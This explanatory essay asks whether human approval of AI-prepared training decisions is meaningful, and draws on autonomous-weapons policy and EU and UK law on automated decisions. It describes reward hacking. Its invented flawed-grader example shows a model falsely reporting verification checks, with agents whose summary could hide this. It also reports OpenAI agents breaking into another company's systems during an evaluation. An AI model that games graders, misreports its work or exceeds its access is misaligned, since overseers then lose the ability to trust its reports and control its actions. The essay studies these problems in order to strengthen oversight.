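# Meaningful Human Control over AI Development Decisions Prepared by AI Systems

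## Which decisions shape an AI model, and how AI systems prepare them

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether a person has a substantive or merely formal part in a decision when a machine has done most of the work leading up to it. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers developed it for autonomous weapons, out of concern that an operator might confirm a target just because a computer had displayed it. The same concern now applies to AI development. At the companies that build the most capable models, AI systems write much of the code, run many of the experiments and draft many of the recommendations that go into the next model, while people keep the formal right to approve. Some of these approvals are real decisions, but others may only confirm what the preparatory work had already settled, and it is hard to tell from outside which are which.

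An *AI development decision* is a choice that shapes a future model by setting its training objective, its training data, or whether and how a training run goes ahead. The person making the decision usually works from a *proposal*, which consists of a recommendation, a summary and supporting evidence. The *preparer* is the AI system, or group of AI systems, that produced the proposal, and the *reviewer* is the person with the formal right to approve or refuse it. Readers need to know roughly how a model is made to see when the reviewer decides and how much can happen beforehand.

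### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, in two main stages.

In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text, code and other material and predicts each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training software scores the predictions with a loss function,

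$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token that really came next. The loss is small when the network gave the right token a high probability, and the software changes $\theta$ step by step to make it smaller. Nothing in this formula describes how the model should behave. The network absorbs grammar, facts, ways of reasoning and a good many bad habits from whatever the data contain, so at this stage the choice of data does most of the shaping.

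Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model now attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or answering a research question, and a grader gives each attempt a score. The grader can be a program that runs tests, a person, or another AI model working from a written list of criteria. Training raises the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

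where $x$ is a task from the collection $D$, $y$ is the attempt that the model $\pi_\theta$ makes at it, and $R$ is the grader's score. Developers often add correction terms, but their wishes for the model's behaviour enter mainly through $R$. If $R$ gives high marks to something they would dislike, training pushes the model towards it just as hard. The usual name for the result is *reward hacking*: the model earns its score by a route that the designers of the task did not intend.

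A *training run* is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters using chosen data and objectives. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run so that they can test it, stop training, or go back to an earlier version.

### What the reviewer signs

A reviewer who approves a training objective is approving a set of tasks, a grader, and the weights used to combine several scores into one. An AI system may have invented the tasks and written the grader's criteria. It may also have run the pilot comparing the new grader with the old one, and drafted the paragraph concluding that the new one agrees better with human judgement. The grader is often an AI model too. A person can read the criteria in ten minutes, but they only describe what the grader should reward. Checking what it actually rewards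 means examining the scores it gives to thousands of attempts.

With data, the gap between the thing and its description is wider still. The reviewer signs a list of sources with their proportions, a set of filtering rules and some documentation. Nobody reads the data. At 250 words a minute, day and night, a single reader would need about 7,600 years for a trillion words, and pretraining collections run to trillions. An AI system may have written the filter, labelled the documents, generated artificial examples to fill gaps, and picked the sample that the reviewer looks at. OpenAI recommends a version of this arrangement. Its guidelines of September 2026 for reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* relates, suggest that AI agents clean up training datasets, with manual review and quality checks alongside. (An agent is an AI model that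 acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser.)

The go-ahead for a training run is the easiest decision to recognize, because someone approves a specific plan with a date, a budget of computing power, a starting checkpoint and a list of safeguards. AI systems may have written the configuration files, forecast the outcome from smaller runs and drafted the risk assessment. People can still refuse or postpone a run, and sometimes they do. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it gathered results from smaller training runs and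 evaluations. The wider tightening of its research environments brought substantial costs and delays. Before going ahead, OpenAI required more evidence that the model was aligned (that it acts as its developers intend), and companies increasingly use AI systems to produce that kind of evidence.

Someone who approves a training run also approves the grader that sets its objective and the dataset it uses. They may not have opened either, assuming that someone else reviewed them earlier. If AI agents prepared the run, the grader and the dataset, that earlier review may have been brief.

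### How much of the work AI systems do

Most of the public figures come from the companies, and they measure different things. The simplest is the share of code written by AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in mid-2026 that Claude writes about 80% of the company's own code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human code review now limits how fast work moves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a measure closer to research, CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, though reproducing a result is easier than deciding which results are worth pursuing.

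Anthropic tried to measure research directly in its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates each area of AI research and development from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work with full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI can complete most of a task end to end, starting from a high-level prompt, with human oversight, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any measured area.

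In AL4 work, which Claude "leads", a person writes the prompt and oversees at the end, and Claude does most of the work in between. The person is in the position of someone reviewing a proposal. "Leads" does not mean that Claude chose the research direction or authorised anything, and Anthropic is explicit that people remain involved. The index counts how often people are in this reviewing position but does not measure how well they review. The count is also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

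OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, which covers a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, up to tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live also points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result. One of those measurements was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly reads this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't show how much of a researcher's work an agent workday equals. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents work on limited parts of it at once. OpenAI's next target, according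 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they give it access to models and free usage. Its staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and internal documents on autonomous research contributions, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff.

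METR's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It attributes most of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of about 80% for AI's share of the present acceleration, which is also quite uncertain.

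Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, put METR's conclusion more strongly in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So in late 2026, people at Anthropic still took part in the most important work, which counts against any claim that human approval there is already an empty formality. This is weaker evidence about next year, and it does not show how closely the researchers check what their AI assistants produce.

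In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees in the study estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. This estimate got more attention than it deserves. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index is biased towards tasks whose results are easy to verify. Judgments about whether a training objective is good are much harder to verify, so a doubling on the index need not mean that AI systems have become twice as good at proposing objectives.

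Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's concession that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons may be good, but readers of the public version still cannot examine much of the evidence behind its conclusions, much like a reviewer who has only the summary. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where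 the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

### Who has the formal right to approve

Governments had little say over individual training decisions in 2026, so companies largely set their own rules on who signs off on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that the same rigour is hard to reach with AI models.

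According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese outlet DoNews, the guidelines also recommend that a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each review the safety case and be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. If a high-priority safety alert goes unacknowledged past its deadline, the run should pause automatically.

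These rules give the managers strong authority, since three people can each stop a run and one of them has safety as a main duty. But if all three rely on one safety case, which AI agents drafted from experiments that other agents ran, an omission in it affects all three decisions, and the second and third signatures add less protection than they appear to. Two measures in the guidelines help with this. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants agents' transcripts kept in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later, and graders tuned to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The storage keeps the raw record available, but a reviewer still has to ask for it.

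OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording requires neither. A new grader belongs to the research stage, before the first of these reviews. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European law, applies its risk process to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, after the training decisions have been made.

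Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its models can do. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, lists escalation of high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. That describes the policy before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. According to the same comparison, Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils for approval once a model reaches an alert threshold.

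A rule triggered by a threshold requires someone to judge whether the model has crossed it, and that judgement can be contested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and judged that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration then under way. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic had also passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This disagreement is among informed people over uncertain data and need not involve bad faith, but it shows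 that a formal trigger for human attention can come too late. Most of these triggers also respond to a model's capability or deployment, not to smaller decisions such as the choice of a single grader or data filter, which a research lead probably approves as routine work.

Scientists outside the companies have asked for something broader. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West, agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval ...". AI systems then led almost none of the work on their successors, so this may have seemed a small requirement. The difference between approval and assistance matters now, because people can approve work with a signature but have to do some of it to assist. At AL4, their share of a task has shrunk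 to a prompt and some oversight. One could argue that this is still assistance. If so, a company can meet the wording of the red line while its researchers understand less each year of what they approve.

### An invented example: the flawed grader

The following case is invented but realistic. A company wants its next model to check its answers before giving them. A group of AI agents proposes a three-week RL run with a new automated grader, itself an AI model, which gives high scores to answers that the model being trained has verified. The agents wrote the grader's criteria, ran a two-day pilot and drafted a two-page summary for the head of research, who has the right to refuse. The summary states the run's purpose and cost and includes a chart. In the pilot, the share of answers that the grader marked as verified rose from 58% to 83%. The agents recommend going ahead with the full run.

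Every number in the summary is correct. The trouble is that the grader reads only the final answer and cannot tell whether a check took place. It rewards answers that look verified. Suppose that an honest attempt at checking succeeds 70% of the time and then earns a score of 1, and that in the remaining cases the model admits that it could not confirm the answer and earns 0.2. The average score for honesty is

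$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

An answer that only claims the model reran the calculation and got the same result scores, say, 0.95 every time. Training raises the average score, so it makes such claims more common and actual checking rarer, and three weeks is plenty of time for this to happen.

The flaw is visible in the raw transcripts, which record each step the model took. In about a quarter of the pilot's transcripts, the model reports a check that does not appear among those steps. If a person compared the reports with the steps in twenty randomly chosen transcripts, the chance of finding no false reports would be about 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$). A reader could not find the problem in the two-page summary, which counts the false reports as the improvement from 58% to 83%.

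The agents may have simply reported the measure the research team asked for, hiding nothing and having no more reason than the team to doubt it. But agents that wanted the run to go ahead could have written the same two-page summary, and the head of research could not tell the difference from the summary alone.

She signs the proposal, and she clearly has the authority to do so. But genuine approval also requires information, understanding and time, and the decision has to depend on the proposal's merits. Hers does not, because the summary would have looked much the same if the grader had been sound, and she would have signed then too. Three weeks later the company has a model that is good at seeming careful, and it may well use that model to help prepare the next run.

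## Meaningful human control in weapons policy and in law on automated decisions

The head of research in the example above could have refused the training run, but she signed off on it without catching the flawed grader. People who work on weapons and data protection faced this problem years before AI companies did. Diplomats in Geneva have argued since 2014 about the role of an officer who confirms a target that a computer has picked. European regulators and judges have had to settle whether a bank clerk or fraud analyst who follows a computer's score has made a decision. People in the two fields apply different tests for human control, partly because they want it for different reasons.

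### How the phrase entered weapons policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons law and is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that its weapon systems would always operate under human control. A month later Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a short paper on British policy, which asked what this promise meant. Someone who switches a weapon on in the morning and leaves it to find its own targets until the evening has some control over it. Article 36 wanted the government to commit to a much stronger standard, meaningful human control over individual attacks.

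States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026). Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies in full to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for obeying it. The principles do not specify how much a person has to do to be in control.

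### What the main accounts require

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing that Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the delegates in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

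From these premises the briefing draws four requirements:

- The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that an operator can find out which goals and what reasoning lay behind its actions.
- The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the setting in which it will operate.
- Someone has to act while that information is still current, and there has to be a way to intervene in time.
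- Particular people have to answer for what they did or failed to do, and know beforehand that they will.

Roff and Moyes allow "timely" intervention to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and say another machine may intervene where people are too slow. That is realistic about missile defence, but an automatic cut-out is human control only in the sense that somebody designed it. They also accept that several people may share control, with one maintaining the weapon, another gathering information and a third giving the order.

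They are much stricter about what a single human decision may cover. Humans must control each attack, because the law of war requires a judgement about civilians and military advantage at that level. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over every attack in it, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human order. They concede that nobody has fixed where one attack ends and another begins. They feared that autonomous weapons would lead people to broaden the meaning of "attack" until one approval covered strikes on scattered objects over a wide area, with the commander knowing less and less about each. Signing off on a three-week training run raises a similar question about how much one approval can cover.

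Roff and Moyes also considered the design of the weapon before a war and accountability afterwards, as well as the moment of use. If a weapon's design makes it unpredictable, an operator cannot fix that in the field. Roff and Moyes doubted that engineers would build in human control unless outsiders expected them to.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from ordinary military practice. Soldiers have long fired guided missiles that home in on a target after launch, and few people think the soldiers lose control by doing so. A good standard would not outlaw such weapons by accident. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a standard with three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful,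 given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

This is less demanding than the Geneva briefing in one respect, since it does not separately require intervention after launch. It is more exact about information, because the operator must know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. Training decisions have no settled equivalent of that test, so a reviewer can know a great deal about a dataset without anyone being able to say whether it is enough.

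Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, asked how people and programs divide the work of choosing a target. His *Staying in the Loop* (2016) sets out five levels of supervisory control.

| Level | The program's part | The person's part | Sharkey's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Deliberates about a target before every attack | The ideal |
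| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses which to attack, if any | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | None | Unacceptable |

Ideally, Sharkey wanted a commander who is fully aware of the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, can notice what has changed since the planning, thinks actively about the attack, has time to deliberate, and can call it off quickly. He would accept a list of suggested targets if the commander considers whether any of them is permissible and which would put civilians at the least risk.

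In the next arrangement, the program selects one target and a person must approve it before anything happens. He rejected this because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. A commander choosing from a list has to compare the options, but one who is shown a single target can approve it without any work and has to look for a reason to refuse.

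A time-limited veto has a further defect, because silence counts as consent. If the operator falls asleep, the attack goes ahead, whereas it would not if the operator's approval were required. OpenAI's guideline that a training run should pause automatically when nobody answers a high-priority alert avoids much the same problem by making the safe option the default.

Sharkey's verdict on approval is probably too sweeping, because it depends on the strength of automation bias, which varies with the task, the display and the operator. His levels are still useful for description, since "a human in the loop" can mean any of the first four.

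### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought it was not enough to focus on the operator's position, because a person can be in the loop, with a button and plenty of time, and still control nothing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of responsibility. In that theory, people have the kind of control over an action that matters for blame if the action comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems made up of people, machines and institutions, and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control.

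*Tracking* requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. This means that the system would have behaved differently if there had been a good reason not to act. *Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must also recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

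A case from the Iraq war illustrates the conditions for meaningful human control. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, using broad criteria based on flight profile. The battery received no answer from the Tornado's identification transponder, which had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

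The people who deployed the battery had reasons to destroy incoming missiles and to spare friendly aircraft. The computer responded to flight profile, a proxy that usually agreed with those reasons. When a friendly aircraft had the profile of a missile, the computer classified it as a missile. The crew could have stopped a wrong classification from leading to a launch, but their training gave them little cause to doubt the display. The system as a whole therefore failed to track the reason for holding fire, even though a person took the final step.

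It is harder to say whether the tracing condition was met. The crew fired, but they had little idea how readily the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The engineers knew the computer's criteria but not the air traffic over Kuwait that night. Senior officers had placed the battery where it lacked its normal communications with headquarters, and perhaps they were best placed to see the danger as a whole. If "in a position to understand" covers someone who could have found out by asking the right questions, the condition probably holds and those officers answer for the deaths, but it fails if the person must actually have understood. Organisations will naturally prefer the first, more generous reading.

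Under this account, unlike Sharkey's, a system might satisfy both conditions with nobody watching when it acts, provided that its design makes it responsive to the right reasons and that someone answers for it. An arrangement that looks well supervised can also fail them. The account is hard to apply because the "relevant" reasons could be the operator's, the commander's, the manufacturer's or the public's, and these conflict. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to order reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour, from an operator's immediate intention to society's general aims. This ordering helps to describe a conflict but does not settle whose reasons should take priority.

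### "Meaningful" and "appropriate"

The United States had its own wording before Article 36 published anything. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and updated in 2023, requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement without keeping control. For example, a commander who knows the weapon, the target and the terrain may judge very well at launch but have no influence over the weapon an hour later. The US wording allows this where the situation justifies it. The US government holds that the right level of judgement varies with the system and the mission, so a defence against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city.

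According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates have defended the formula with three arguments. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgement in telling civilians from combatants, weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, and taking precautions. The second is that a fixed standard of control would put armies that obey it at a disadvantage to those that don't. The third is that people remain accountable whatever the technology does. The United States has added that too much attention to technical control over machines can distract from the commander's responsibility.

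The last point has some merit, because a rule about buttons and screens is easy to satisfy on paper. But responsibility without control is also a problem. Roff and Moyes point out that the law holds commanders answerable for their subordinates' crimes only where they had effective control over those subordinates. If commanders have no real influence over what a weapon does, naming them as responsible gives everyone else an excuse without making the weapon any safer. The Lieber Institute article, which is mostly respectful of the American position, cites reports from Gaza that operators confirmed so many computer-generated targets that their approval became nominal. It acknowledges that those systems and rules of engagement differ markedly from American doctrine, but still warns that a flexible standard may turn out to be more formal than substantive.

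Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" complain that nobody knows what "meaningful" means and that its promoters prefer to keep it vague. Roff and Moyes, who promote the phrase, largely agree. They write that the particulars were left open to encourage conversation and agreement, and that the adjective mainly signals that policymakers still have to supply a definition. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, partly defended this imprecision in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She argued that it helps a standard win broad support and survive changes in technology, but that states should at least interpret the standard in a way that does not weaken the existing protections of humanitarian law.

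The vagueness did make some agreement possible. In September 2026 Russia and Austria both said that human control over these weapons is important, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia added that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria wanted a treaty. A phrase that both states accept can help start negotiations, but it gives an engineer or a reviewer no usable guidance. "Appropriate" is no more specific, and the American delegation values it because it is open to interpretation.

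### What the control is for

People disagree about human control partly because they want it for different purposes but argue as if there were one correct arrangement. There are at least five such purposes.

If the purpose of human control is safety, people should take part wherever evidence shows that their involvement reduces errors. That may be early in the design, or nowhere. If tests show that an operator who can override a machine makes more mistakes than the machine alone, there is no safety reason to keep the override.

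Responsibility requires clarity about who answers for an outcome. An organisation can assign this role somewhat arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is known in advance and the person has enough explanation to form a justified belief about the system. Otherwise, they can plead ignorance, often with good reason. A technical tool that explains the machine's output might provide accountability in the narrower sense of knowing why the outcome was A and not B, but a person must still take responsibility for it.

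Some people object to killing by machine as an affront to human dignity, even if the machine never errs. They believe a person must make the final decision to kill, and that choices made years earlier by a well-informed designer are no substitute.

In parole, welfare or medical decisions, human control may serve consent and democratic participation. The people affected by a decision need that control most. They have to understand the decision well enough to object to it, so review by an expert they never see does not help them much.

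Finally, an institution may want a visible human presence because it reassures the public. A safety driver in an automated car might do this even if accident rates stay the same. This may not be a respectable purpose, but it explains why many decisions require a human signature.

These purposes can conflict. A last-second human veto over an air-defence system serves dignity but may make the system less safe. Making a named official responsible for a decision may not make it more accurate. For an AI development decision, the main purposes are presumably safety and responsibility, which may call for different people.

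### Where the weapons talks stood at the end of 2026

From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text" of possible elements for an international instrument. According to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of 8 November 2024 included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the prohibition had softened to a statement, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

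The draft requires a responsible chain of command to operate the weapon and a person to assess the legal obligations. It also requires limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake by itself. The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Operators must be able to deactivate it in good time, unless it can neutralise itself. Elsewhere the draft calls for realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, and it extends human judgement and control throughout the weapon's life cycle.

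Most of these measures restrict the weapon before it is used. None requires a person to approve each target, and a cap on the number of autonomous engagements implies that there may be several. The measures therefore differ considerably from what Article 36 demanded in 2013. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked delegates at one session whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target by itself. The draft suggests that they can, at least for some weapons.

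In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control over the whole life cycle of autonomous weapons. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. At the expert group's last meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged delegates to keep the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", and to keep the rule that only a person can change the targets and the mission.

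The group adopted its final report by consensus a few days later. The wording had changed to "control and human judgment", whose grammar leaves open whether the control must be human. According to an automatic UN transcript, Greece accepted the change but preferred the earlier version. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" among that week's side events.

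According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the report. The final version drops earlier references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These deletions remove much of what Roff and Moyes had asked of the technology. The report keeps part of what tracing needs. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair said when presenting it that it included a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the document as non-binding and adds that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. The report is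 nevertheless the first consensus text to contain both a characterisation of these weapons and an acceptance that lawful use requires control and human judgement.

Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not mean constant direct control in every phase of use, according to another automatic UN transcript. The delegate added that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training datasets.

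The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The treaty works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations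 in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

After more than a decade, there was still no binding international definition of human control over weapons, and the agreed wording had become less substantive in the final year. States broadly accept the second premise of the 2016 briefing, that merely pressing a button is not enough for human control, but they have not agreed on what would be enough.

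### Legal tests of a real human decision

Data protection law addresses human control through the rights of the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that other laws authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

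Article 22's word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a nominal human step, such as having an employee click "confirm" on every output. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines, revised in February 2018, which state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies an automated profile, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

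Courts have since applied the idea to companies. Drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts because its software had flagged signs of fraud. Uber replied that specialised staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held, for at least some of the drivers, that this involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken with the drivers in person. The court expected evidence that the reviewers could affect the result, not only that a review team existed. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court treated fraud probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions whose logic Ola had to explain to its drivers.

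In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a step before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had been calculated. SCHUFA argued that it only supplies the score and the bank makes the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

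This ruling is the closest thing in law to a test for decisions that someone else has prepared. The judges looked at how far the outcome followed the score and gave little weight to who formally decided. However, they set no numerical threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish an idle reviewer from an attentive bank clerk who finds little to correct because the scores are good. The Amsterdam court's questions about competence and actual influence partly address this problem.

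Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made "meaningful", the adjective diplomats in Geneva could not agree on, a legal term. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Much of the term's meaning is still unsettled, and ministers can issue regulations that specify which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The Act also relaxes the law by letting organisations make more kinds of significant decision automatically if they provide safeguards.

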